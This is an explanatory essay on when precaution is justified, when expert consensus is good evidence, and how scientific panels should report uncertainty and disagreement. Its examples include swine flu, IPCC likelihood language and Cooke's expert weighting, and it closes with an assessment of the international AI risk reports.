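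Admirers see Asilomar as a model of prudence because the scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, said how little they knew, and loosened the rules as they learned more. The pause held up some experiments for months, and by the end of the decade scientists had used genetic engineering to produce human insulin. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the precautions had been a waste of effort, but he was relying on results nobody had in 1974.

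Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the politics of science, argued in 2015 that the Asilomar meeting had also framed its question too narrowly, reducing a broad public issue to laboratory safety. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and the participants said little about deliberately releasing modified organisms. Nearly all the participants came from the field that wanted to resume work. People who lived near the laboratories had no say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. After months of study, a panel of residents recommended allowing the experiments with some extra safeguards.

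Both views can be right because they concern different questions. Asilomar dealt well with laboratory safety, partly because experiments could answer that question within a few years. The narrow agenda also helped participants agree in under four days. But their agreement offered little guidance on whether farmers should plant modified crops or doctors should alter embryos, and governments had to take up both questions later.

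### When a false alarm is a reasonable precaution

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the loss is above 1%:

probability × 100 > 1

If the true probability is 5%, acting on twenty such warnings costs 20 and prevents, on average, one loss of 100. But the other 19 warnings will look like mistakes, because nothing would have happened anyway.

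A single disaster that doesn't happen is therefore very weak evidence against the person who warned of it. Even a run of them proves little, because if twenty separate dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That chance falls below 5% only with 59 such dangers, and we can't build a record that long for some dangers, including the worst ones AI experts warn about.

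The arithmetic can justify acting on a small probability, but not exaggerating it. An official who thinks the chance is 5% should say so, but Mathews wrote "will". The calculation also depends on honest estimates of the cost and the loss. Someone who imagined a loss a million times the cost could justify the same measure at a probability of one in a million, so a warning needs evidence for both the size of the harm and its probability. The cost has to include side effects and the trust that officials lose when nothing happens. A measure that passes the test may still be worse than a cheaper one.

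Swine flu shows how much this last point matters. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination at about one in two million, so vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. If a pandemic would have killed 30,000 people whom the vaccine could save (a hypothetical figure), vaccinating everyone would have meant fewer expected deaths than doing nothing as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.3%. Every member of the committee seems to have thought the chance was higher than that.

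It is harder to choose between vaccinating at once and making the vaccine but waiting for a second outbreak before using it. Suppose that in a pandemic, waiting would lose a tenth of those lives, or 3,000, because flu spreads so fast. If the chance of a pandemic is 5%, waiting would lose 150 lives on average and prevent about 95 vaccine deaths that would have occurred without a pandemic, so Sencer was right to want to start at once. If the chance is 1%, waiting would lose 30 lives and prevent 99 such deaths, so Alexander was right. The two policies lead to the same number of deaths on average when the chance is about 3%.

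Nobody in March 1976 knew how often the vaccine would cause paralysis, so the committee could not have done this exact calculation. But on these figures, the break-even point falls within the 2% to 20% range its members had in mind. They could all agree that a pandemic was "possible" while holding odds that called for different policies, and they would have discovered this if they had shared their numbers. Answering Alexander's question would also have helped, because they would have known how far the odds had to fall, after months without a case, before they should leave the vaccine in storage.

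## When is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

When President Ford asked whether to go ahead with swine flu vaccination, everyone in the room raised a hand. That agreement should have reassured him far more than one expert's opinion if each person had weighed the evidence separately, but little more than the opinion of one or two eminent colleagues if most of the others were following them.

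### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose each judge on a panel answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one judge's mistake gives no clue to whether another is mistaken. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the panel grows, mistakes become less likely to outnumber correct answers.

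The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority on a panel of 101 only about 2%. A bigger panel is therefore more likely to be wrong on any question that experts tend to get wrong because of their training. The philosopher Boaz Miller adds in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that in real disputes it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the judges are independent or better than chance.

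Real experts read the same papers and often make the same mistakes, and a standard statistical formula shows how much this costs. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a number, and the error in each estimate has variance *σ*² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter). The error in their average then has variance

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Here *r* is the average correlation between two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For *m* fully independent experts the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

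*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 divided by 20.8, or about five.

| Experts | Worth if *r* = 0.05 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is *r*, a group can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent experts, however large it gets. When *r* is 0.2, that limit is five, so adding 900 experts to the first hundred improves their average estimate very little. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's contributes about a fifth as much information as the original hundred do together. The formula applies to averages, but majority votes are limited in much the same way. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right only about 68% of the time.

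Experts' errors become correlated for several reasons. They may share data or assumptions, as the ozone modellers did. They may have the same training, like the hospital doctors who advised the World Health Organization on airborne spread without an aerosol physicist among them. They may depend on the same funder, as most researchers on leaded petrol did for forty years. Or they may defer to each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion. In his account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

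The formula describes how errors scatter, so it doesn't account for an error that everyone shares. If the readings of a hundred thermometers scatter independently around a temperature two degrees too high, their average will be very precise but still about two degrees too high. Measuring *r* also requires a record of the same experts' errors on many similar questions, which a single dispute can't provide.

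It also unfairly treats all dependence among scientists as a loss. Researchers who divide up the work and rely on each other's results usually learn more than they would alone. If they worked in isolation, their errors would be independent, but they would probably make many more of them.

### Miller's three conditions

A reader who can't measure the correlation can still ask why the experts agree. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposes treating this as detective work. Experts might agree because they know the answer, but there are other explanations. They may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. Something may have misled them all. Or they may have decided to present a united front whatever the evidence. In his view, a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge explains it better than any of these, and he gives three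 conditions for that:

- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same rules of evidence.
- **Converging evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in the ways that might have biased them, such as who pays them.

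Each condition is a matter of degree. The agreement from the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo did poorly on shared standards. By one scholar's account, delegates could all sign because terms such as "reproductive rights" were loose enough for each side to read in its own way. But experts don't have to agree about everything. Physicists have argued for a century about what quantum mechanics means, but they use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results, so their consensus covers the results and not the interpretation.

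The case against smoking met the condition of converging evidence well, since errors in smokers' memories could not explain tumours in mice. The consensus that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, which most doctors accepted for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, met it poorly. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have disproved the rival theory, that bacteria caused ulcers, and its author was far more eminent than the theory's remaining supporters. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to look further, because they sold patented acid-reducing drugs that patients took for years, while a course of antibiotics might cure them. In 1984 Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, swallowed the bacteria, fell ill and treated himself with antibiotics. He and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

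Miller uses the ulcer case to argue against another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, who had claimed that a large and varied group is unlikely to agree unless it knows something. Respect for an eminent author, a belief about stomach acid and a commercial interest were largely unrelated, yet all favoured the same wrong answer. A reader therefore has to check the evidence as well as how varied the experts are.

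Checking the evidence isn't enough to show that a consensus is right. Miller imagines a consensus that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, supported by seemingly sound population studies, chemical analysis and other work. If we then learn that tobacco companies funded every study, we have another good explanation for why the studies agree, even though the evidence itself hasn't changed. Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of medicine, replies that strict methods for weighing evidence can guard against this problem. He argues that diversity among experts matters only because it helps to bring in more evidence, and that too much of it makes shared methods harder to apply. He may be right about panels that have such methods and the time to use them. But most readers of a consensus statement can't check how a panel weighed hundreds of studies, though they can often find out who funded them.

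### Vickers's 95% rule

Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, offers a simpler test that doesn't require looking at the evidence. He argues that a claim will never be overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned.

That record is impressive but hard to check. Nineteenth-century physicists were very sure of some claims that turned out to be false. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* (2023), answers that these physicists don't count because they were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, and that he can require as much diversity as he likes. He can, because he offers the rule only as a sufficient condition, so a claim that fails it may still be true. But a historian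 who decides which communities were diverse enough already knows which ones were wrong. Probably no one polled the physicists of 1890, or the ulcer specialists of 1970, on whether they would use the word "fact" either.

Polling scientists today is difficult too. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Even on this question, only 93.2% of the 6,807 who replied agreed, which is below 95%.

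Some of the shortfall came from the wording. At Argentina's national research council only 78% agreed, possibly because "beyond reasonable doubt" sounded odd in Spanish, or because the invitation came from a philosopher and seemed like a philosophical puzzle. Six months later, over 99% of the 143 scientists there who replied to a second question agreed that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease. The percentage also depends on whether one counts neutral answers and whether "strongly agree" weighs more than "agree". Vickers and colleagues conclude that comparing results with a baseline from the same method is better than looking for a fixed percentage.

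The survey also illustrates correlated judgement. Physicists agreed at almost exactly the same rate as everyone else (93.5%), though few of them can have studied the virus. Vickers and colleagues defend including them because a narrow group of specialists can become an echo chamber, and because scientists are entitled to use indirect evidence such as their trust in other fields. That defence is reasonable, but the physicists were mostly reporting that they trust virologists, and several thousand such answers add much less to the case for a virus than several thousand separate investigations would.

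One advantage of percentages over lists of names is that they show how small a share of scientists a long list can represent. More than a thousand people with scientific or technical qualifications have signed a statement doubting Darwinian evolution. If "scientist" is defined as broadly as that list requires, there are at least ten million in the world, so a thousand signatories would leave 99.99% who haven't signed.

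The more serious objection for anyone dealing with a new risk is that young fields rarely reach 95% agreement. The ozone negotiators of 1987 could not have met that standard on the cause of the Antarctic hole, because most scientists still thought it might be natural. Vickers accepts that a government that must decide quickly may have to act on the most likely explanation. His rule is useful for telling people that they can stop arguing about whether smoking causes cancer, but most of the hard decisions about a danger have already been made by the time scientists reach that level of agreement.

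### The case against seeking consensus

If agreement is informative only when it arises for the right reasons, trying to produce it may make it less informative. In 1956 leading American geneticists wrote a National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The report presented a united view, so readers could not tell how widely the geneticists disagreed about what doses were safe. According to the historian and philosopher John Beatty, the geneticists feared that physicists would take over the subject if they looked divided, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

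Unanimity is a little suspicious for another reason. Suppose the evidence for a claim is so good that each of 100 experts, judging independently, has a 95% chance of accepting it. The chance that more than 90 accept it is about 97%, but the chance that all 100 do is only about 0.6%. When a large panel has no dissenters, someone may have picked the members for their views, or the doubters may have kept quiet.

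In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that a panel's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority nobody can dismiss makes the discussion better. The minority has to believe what it argues, so appointing a devil's advocate is not enough. They recommend that members agree only that the discussion was adequate and that the majority's conclusion can stand as the group's position, with the disagreement reported accurately beside it.

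The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, goes further and argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so consensus deserves no special status. She later studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran from 1977 to 2013, in which panels heard evidence on a medical question and wrote a statement within days. As Miller summarises her criticism, a statement is premature if the evidence is too weak and redundant if the evidence is already clear. A conference helps only in the period between, when there is enough evidence but doctors haven't yet seen what it means, and the NIH usually missed that period. She also cites studies in which discussion pushed groups towards more extreme views, and she prefers combining members' separate judgements.

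After serving on a panel about geoengineering, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz complained in *Nature* in 2011 that drafting a consensus report is more like politics than science, because members bargain over words and leave out much of what is interesting. He thought politicians would be better served by the full range of plausible expert views. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann worry that when the public comes to expect scientists to agree, opponents of a policy can treat any disagreement as a reason to do nothing, and scientists with honest doubts come under pressure to hide them.

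### Why decision-makers still want one answer

Government ministers have to decide whether to ban a chemical even when experts are divided, and if scientists don't combine the evidence, somebody less qualified will. Presenting the full range of expert views, as Sarewitz proposes, could also let each government pick whichever one suited it, as the competing ozone reports did before 1985. Velasco and colleagues argue more generally that consensus gives policy a stable foundation, and that without it governments are liable to scrap rules and start again.

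Solomon's criticism also assumes that a consensus conference is meant to discover something. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel distinguish agreement within a science from agreement at the point where science meets policy. The second kind concerns questions that researchers don't normally ask, such as what a family doctor should prescribe. The NIH's 1994 conference on ulcers supports both sides. It recommended antibiotics for infected patients ten years after Marshall's experiment. Clinical trials had already shown that the antibiotics worked, so researchers learned little from the conference. But many doctors were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs, and they needed someone with authority to tell them to change the treatment.

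The two positions are closer than they look, because a panel can give one usable answer without being unanimous. It can tell a minister that seven of its ten members put a risk above 5% and three put it below 1%, and the minister can act on that. The critics object to statements that omit the minority's view. The omission matters most when the harm is unlikely but severe, because a minority's estimate is then most likely to change the decision.

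### Should an AI conference build consensus?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani proposes bringing this kind of exercise to artificial intelligence. NeurIPS is the field's leading research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that many bodies produce evidence about AI and a few summarise it, notably the International AI Safety Report, which he co-wrote, but that none has a process for getting scientists to agree. He suggests three low-cost trials: a working group that meets all year, a conference track for papers that survey or reconcile existing views, and public debates with surveys of attendees before and after.

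His two sample topics are narrow and practical. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods those are. Governments have also relied on the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which developers to regulate. A 2023 American order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers support such thresholds, some think they are a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

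The proposal meets Miller's first condition better than the many disagreements among AI researchers would suggest, because deciding which tests are valid would help to create shared standards. As a modest precedent, Bommasani notes that experts broadly agree that the risk of releasing a model openly should be compared with the risk that would exist without the release, even though they disagree about how large the difference is.

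Converging evidence is harder to find because researchers often run the same popular tests on the same few models, so a flaw in one test could affect hundreds of papers. Bommasani also notes that some of the most important evidence, such as what people use these models for, is still very scarce.

Diversity is the weakest point. NeurIPS draws people from many countries and branches of AI, but Bommasani acknowledges that it depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that companies are well represented among its attendees and leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because a conference can't replace half its field the way an editor can choose a reviewer with no stake in a paper. Declaring the interest wouldn't be enough either, as Miller's imaginary tobacco studies show. A gathering of AI researchers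 may also lack the people best placed to notice what it overlooks, such as specialists in testing human abilities, who have argued for a century about whether tests measure what they are meant to.

Bommasani expects two other objections. Many researchers will say that policy isn't the conference's job, and he replies that it already publishes work on policy and that its scope has always grown. Others will say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour within a couple of years and others consider it a normal technology. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure. That agreement would fall far short of Vickers's 95% on the big questions, but a regulator can choose a test before those questions are settled.

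He wrote the paper before the UN set up its scientific panel on AI, which complicates his case. By his own argument, parallel attempts at consensus can do harm by splitting the agreement they are meant to build. NeurIPS might be more useful checking the official panels than competing with them, and the surveys he proposes would suit that role well. Researchers answer more independently before a debate but are better informed after it, so surveying them at both points would show how far the discussion had moved them. The organisers could also report answers separately for researchers with and without industry funding. If both groups judged the same tests valid, industry money would be a much less likely explanation for their agreement.

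## How should a panel report uncertainty and disagreement?

A panel has to word its doubts so that ministers read them correctly. British advisers found that mad cow disease was "most unlikely" to harm people, and ministers mostly repeated this without its caveat. The phrase "most unlikely" also had no agreed meaning. The IPCC tries to avoid that problem by defining its terms in advance.

### The climate panel's two scales

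The IPCC's rules, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, use two scales. The likelihood scale ties seven phrases to probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
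| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" covers any probability from 66% to 100%. Authors who can be more exact should give a narrower range, such as 90–95%. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

The confidence scale describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. No formula converts the ratings into a level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings instead of a confidence level.

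Confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A panel could have low confidence in a 95% chance of some change if that figure came from a single small study that nobody has repeated.

The rules also cover how authors reach their judgements. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them, which the swine flu advisers of 1976 never did. They also encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes that would do great harm.

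*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that the likelihood phrases have no single meaning, because the IPCC calculates some with one school of statistics and some with another. It suggests reading them only as measures of how well the evidence fits a finding. The theoretical point is fair, but differences in how readers interpret the phrases are probably a bigger problem in practice.

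### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 climate report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group had no guide to the probability phrases, another could open the IPCC's table of their meanings at any time by clicking a button, and two more saw a range of figures printed beside each phrase.

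When the text gave no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 41% when it did. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. A separate table of the ranges helped only a little, although most reports rely on one. When asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that "very likely" could mean, only 6% of the people with the table kept entirely to 90% or above, compared with 3% of those without it.

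People who saw no numbers gave both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" a median value of 33%. With numbers, the medians were 24% and 17%. The experiment itself may have caused some of this confusion, because the researchers reversed some of the IPCC's statements to get enough examples. This produced double negatives, such as heat waves being very unlikely not to become more frequent.

Later studies found the same pattern in other groups. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found that adding numbers to phrases such as "very likely" helped readers whatever their political views. In 2014 Budescu's team published a survey of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. The news site SciDev.Net reports that 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when the numbers were included (Verma, Howgego and Padma). According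 to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people put "very likely" at around 70%, and the numbers doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme phrases.

Even with the right range printed in front of them, 60% of people gave the wrong one. Budescu thinks some of them let their own views about the climate influence their answers, and better wording can't do much about that. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries, told SciDev.Net that no change was needed because none of the 195 governments had seriously objected to the phrases. But people who misread a phrase usually don't know it, so they have no reason to object.

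The choice of phrase also affects how much agreement readers think there is. In one of eight experiments by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 802 British people read a forecast about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it:

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists expected to agree |
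|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 |
| There is a small probability | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

All four wordings describe roughly the same probability, but "unlikely" made many readers think that scientists disagreed. The effect was weaker, and sometimes absent, when the forecast went beyond what people already expected. Still, numbers are easy to add and reduce both misunderstandings.

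Numerical probabilities don't help if the event is vague. The IPCC, for example, called a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current very unlikely. Two readers could agree that "very unlikely" means less than 10% and still have very different changes in mind. Budescu and colleagues therefore advise panels to define the event before attaching a probability to it.

### Testing the experts first

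When no model can supply a probability, a panel has to rely on experts' judgement, and some experts are much better than others at knowing how little they know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s for finding out which ones. It is a form of structured expert judgment:

1. Experts answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, but the experts don't.
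2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The organisers score each expert's calibration, which is how well these chances match what happened, and precision, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.
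5. They use the weights to average the experts' forecasts on the real question.

For example, two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each answer 20 test questions. The table shows where the true answers fell in relation to their estimates:

| | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
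| Ben | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Ben is overconfident, because six answers fell outside his ranges when he should have expected two. Cooke's method measures the mismatch as

2*q* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *q* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers in each column and *p* is the share that perfect calibration would put there. This comes to 0.9 for Ana and 6.1 for Ben. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, which is about 0.83 for Ana and 0.10 for Ben.

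Suppose Ben's narrower ranges earn him a precision score of 2, against 1 for Ana. Their products are 0.83 for Ana and 0.20 for Ben, so Ana gets about 80% of the weight and Ben about 20%. If Ana then puts the chance of some disaster at 10% and Ben puts it at 1%, the combined forecast is:

(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 8.2%

A plain average would give 5.5%. Ben's precision doubled his score, but his poor calibration cost him far more.

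### The ice-sheet study

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's method on the question that the climate panel had been unable to answer in 2007. In early 2018, 22 ice-sheet specialists attended two-day workshops, 13 in Washington and nine near London. They discussed the questions, which included 16 test questions, as a group but answered them privately. Beforehand, they received a sample question from an earlier study: how much ice had Iceland's main ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10?

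Only eight of the 22 passed the calibration cut-off, so the headline results leave out the other 14. A stricter cut-off would have scored slightly better but left only two experts, and the team wanted both workshops represented. The eight experts' combined forecast for how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 was:

| Warming by 2100 | Middle estimate | 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|
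| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues added the other causes of sea-level rise and estimated a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres in the warmer case. Under high emissions, the top of the experts' likely range for the ice sheets was 94 centimetres, compared with 35 in the IPCC's 2013 range. The experts were also more uncertain than in a similar exercise in 2012, because six years of research had shown them more ways the ice could behave. A widening range therefore does not mean that a field is failing.

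### Does skill on test questions carry over?

The method has a fairly good record on questions that researchers can check. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 uses of it between 2006 and 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were well calibrated, and the weighted forecasts were generally more accurate and more precise than plain averages. Cooke was judging his own method, and he also co-wrote the ice-sheet study.

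An earlier comparison was less convincing because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, it scored the weighted forecasts on the same test questions that had set the weights. Later checks used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts, and weighting still did better in 26 of 33 studies.

Another weakness is that most studies ask about ten questions, too few to detect small differences in calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. A low cut-off for excluding experts is still fairly safe. The ice-sheet study excluded experts who scored below 0.01, and a perfectly calibrated expert would score that badly only about once in a hundred tries. The exact weights given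 to the remaining experts are less reliable.

None of these checks shows that the method works for unprecedented events, because every test question, including those that researchers hold back, must have a known answer. An expert who judges Iceland's glaciers well may have no special insight into the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which nobody has observed. If the whole field has overlooked a process, the best-scoring experts have probably overlooked it too, and weighting can't correct for that.

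The test is still useful for unprecedented events because it can expose overconfidence. If an expert's ranges are too narrow on familiar questions, there is little reason to expect them to be wide enough on unfamiliar ones. Passing the test is weaker evidence. It shows that an expert can judge the limits of ordinary knowledge in the field, but not that the expert can foresee something new.

### When readers mistake the question

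A panel can be right, and word its answer carefully, and still mislead people who think it answered a different question. The cancer agency IARC has this problem regularly, as it did with processed meat. Its full scale has four groups:

- **Group 1:** causes cancer in humans.
- **Group 2A:** probably causes cancer.
- **Group 2B:** possibly causes cancer.
- **Group 3:** the evidence doesn't allow a classification.

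IARC's groups resemble the IPCC's confidence scale because they rate the evidence. But "probably" sounds like a term from the IPCC's likelihood scale, and IARC attaches no number to it. A reader could easily take "probably carcinogenic" to mean that someone who eats red meat will probably get cancer.

In July 2023 IARC put aspartame, a sweetener in diet drinks, in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". On the same day, a separate UN committee on food additives reported on the size of the risk and kept its safe daily limit at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soda a day to exceed that limit. Publishing the two findings together gave readers the context to interpret "possibly", but Reuters had reported IARC's finding two weeks earlier, without the committee's.

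### Ways of showing disagreement

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the IPCC had established the basic facts of climate change, and that policymakers now also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus can leave out. They wanted assessments to cover structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model includes the right processes, more fully. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues, 2011) found that assessments of ozone and of the West Antarctic ice sheet dealt fairly well with doubt about the numbers in their models, but did much worse with structural uncertainty and sometimes avoided it.

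Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and Dale Jamieson explained one reason for this in *Scientific American* in 2019. Suppose most members of a panel think an answer lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can accept that 1 to 10 is possible, so the panel reports that range and leaves out the possibility of 100, although nobody has disproved it.

*Discerning Experts* recommends that assessments stop treating a single agreed position as the goal, and that they report and explain disagreements. It contrasts consensus with the US Supreme Court's practice of publishing majority and minority opinions. Panels that need an agreed text don't have to give it up entirely, because members who disagree about a finding can often agree on how uncertain it is.

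A minority report is the most direct way to show dissent. In 1980 a National Academy of Sciences committee on low doses of radiation published its estimates of cancer risk with two dissents. Edward Radford, who chaired the committee, thought the estimates were too low, and Harald Rossi thought they were too high. Readers could see who disagreed and why. But a minority report can make one member's view look as weighty as all the others' combined, and anyone who dislikes the main finding can quote only the dissent.

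A panel can include its disagreement in the main finding by giving a range and naming the causes of the spread. Bamber and colleagues asked their 22 experts why the ice sheets had been losing ice faster. For Greenland, 18 blamed mainly outside causes such as warming. For West Antarctica, seven blamed mainly outside causes, seven blamed mainly natural variation, and eight gave the two equal weight. A coastal planner can learn from these answers that the Antarctic forecast depends on an open question, and which research could settle it. Reporting a range with its causes is probably the most useful approach to most disagreements, but it works only if the panel knows why its members differ.

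When nobody can assign a reliable probability to a severe outcome, a panel should describe it in a separate worst-case statement. The IPCC did this with a separate curve for poorly understood ice processes. According to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*, the 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.55 to 0.90 metres by 2100 with fairly high emissions, and a separate figure of 1.61 metres for very high emissions. Newspapers may report the worst case as the forecast, so the panel should state plainly what would have to happen first.

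### Does visible disagreement cost trust?

Panels often hide dissent because they fear the public will stop believing them. Oreskes told Living Lab Radio that the evidence shows people trust scientists more when they are honest about what they don't know. But Juanchich and colleagues cite some experiments in which admitting uncertainty made experts look less competent and others in which it raised trust.

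The effect of reporting uncertainty seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that showing scientists in conflict tended to have bad effects, while giving error ranges and probabilities tended to help or do nothing. In a 2019 experiment on sea level by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans trusted scientists more when a forecast came with both a best and a worst case. Adding only a worst case did not raise trust. The benefit of giving both disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict.

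A panel can therefore expect to lose some trust if it says only that its members disagree, and probably less if it also gives the range of their views and explains why they differ. These experiments mostly measure how people react to a single message soon after reading it, so they can't show what happens when a panel hides its doubts for years and then has to reverse itself, as the British government did over beef.

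## How do the international AI risk assessments measure up?

In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, published its first assessment of artificial intelligence. The panel describes its job as documenting both the consensus and the disagreements among scientists. In a disclaimer near the front, it calls the report "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers can't tell from the disclaimer which points some members doubted, or how many members doubted them.

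### Who writes, approves and pays for them

The longest-running assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates in autumn 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

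The UK government (2025) also provides the secretariat, and has promised to keep doing so until the report has a suitable long-term home. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The text does not need government approval, so the refusal could not block it. But the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures, so its government is probably best placed to act on the findings.

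The UN panel has a broader remit and a more formal appointment process. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the founder of eBay set up, have given the panel money or in-kind support.

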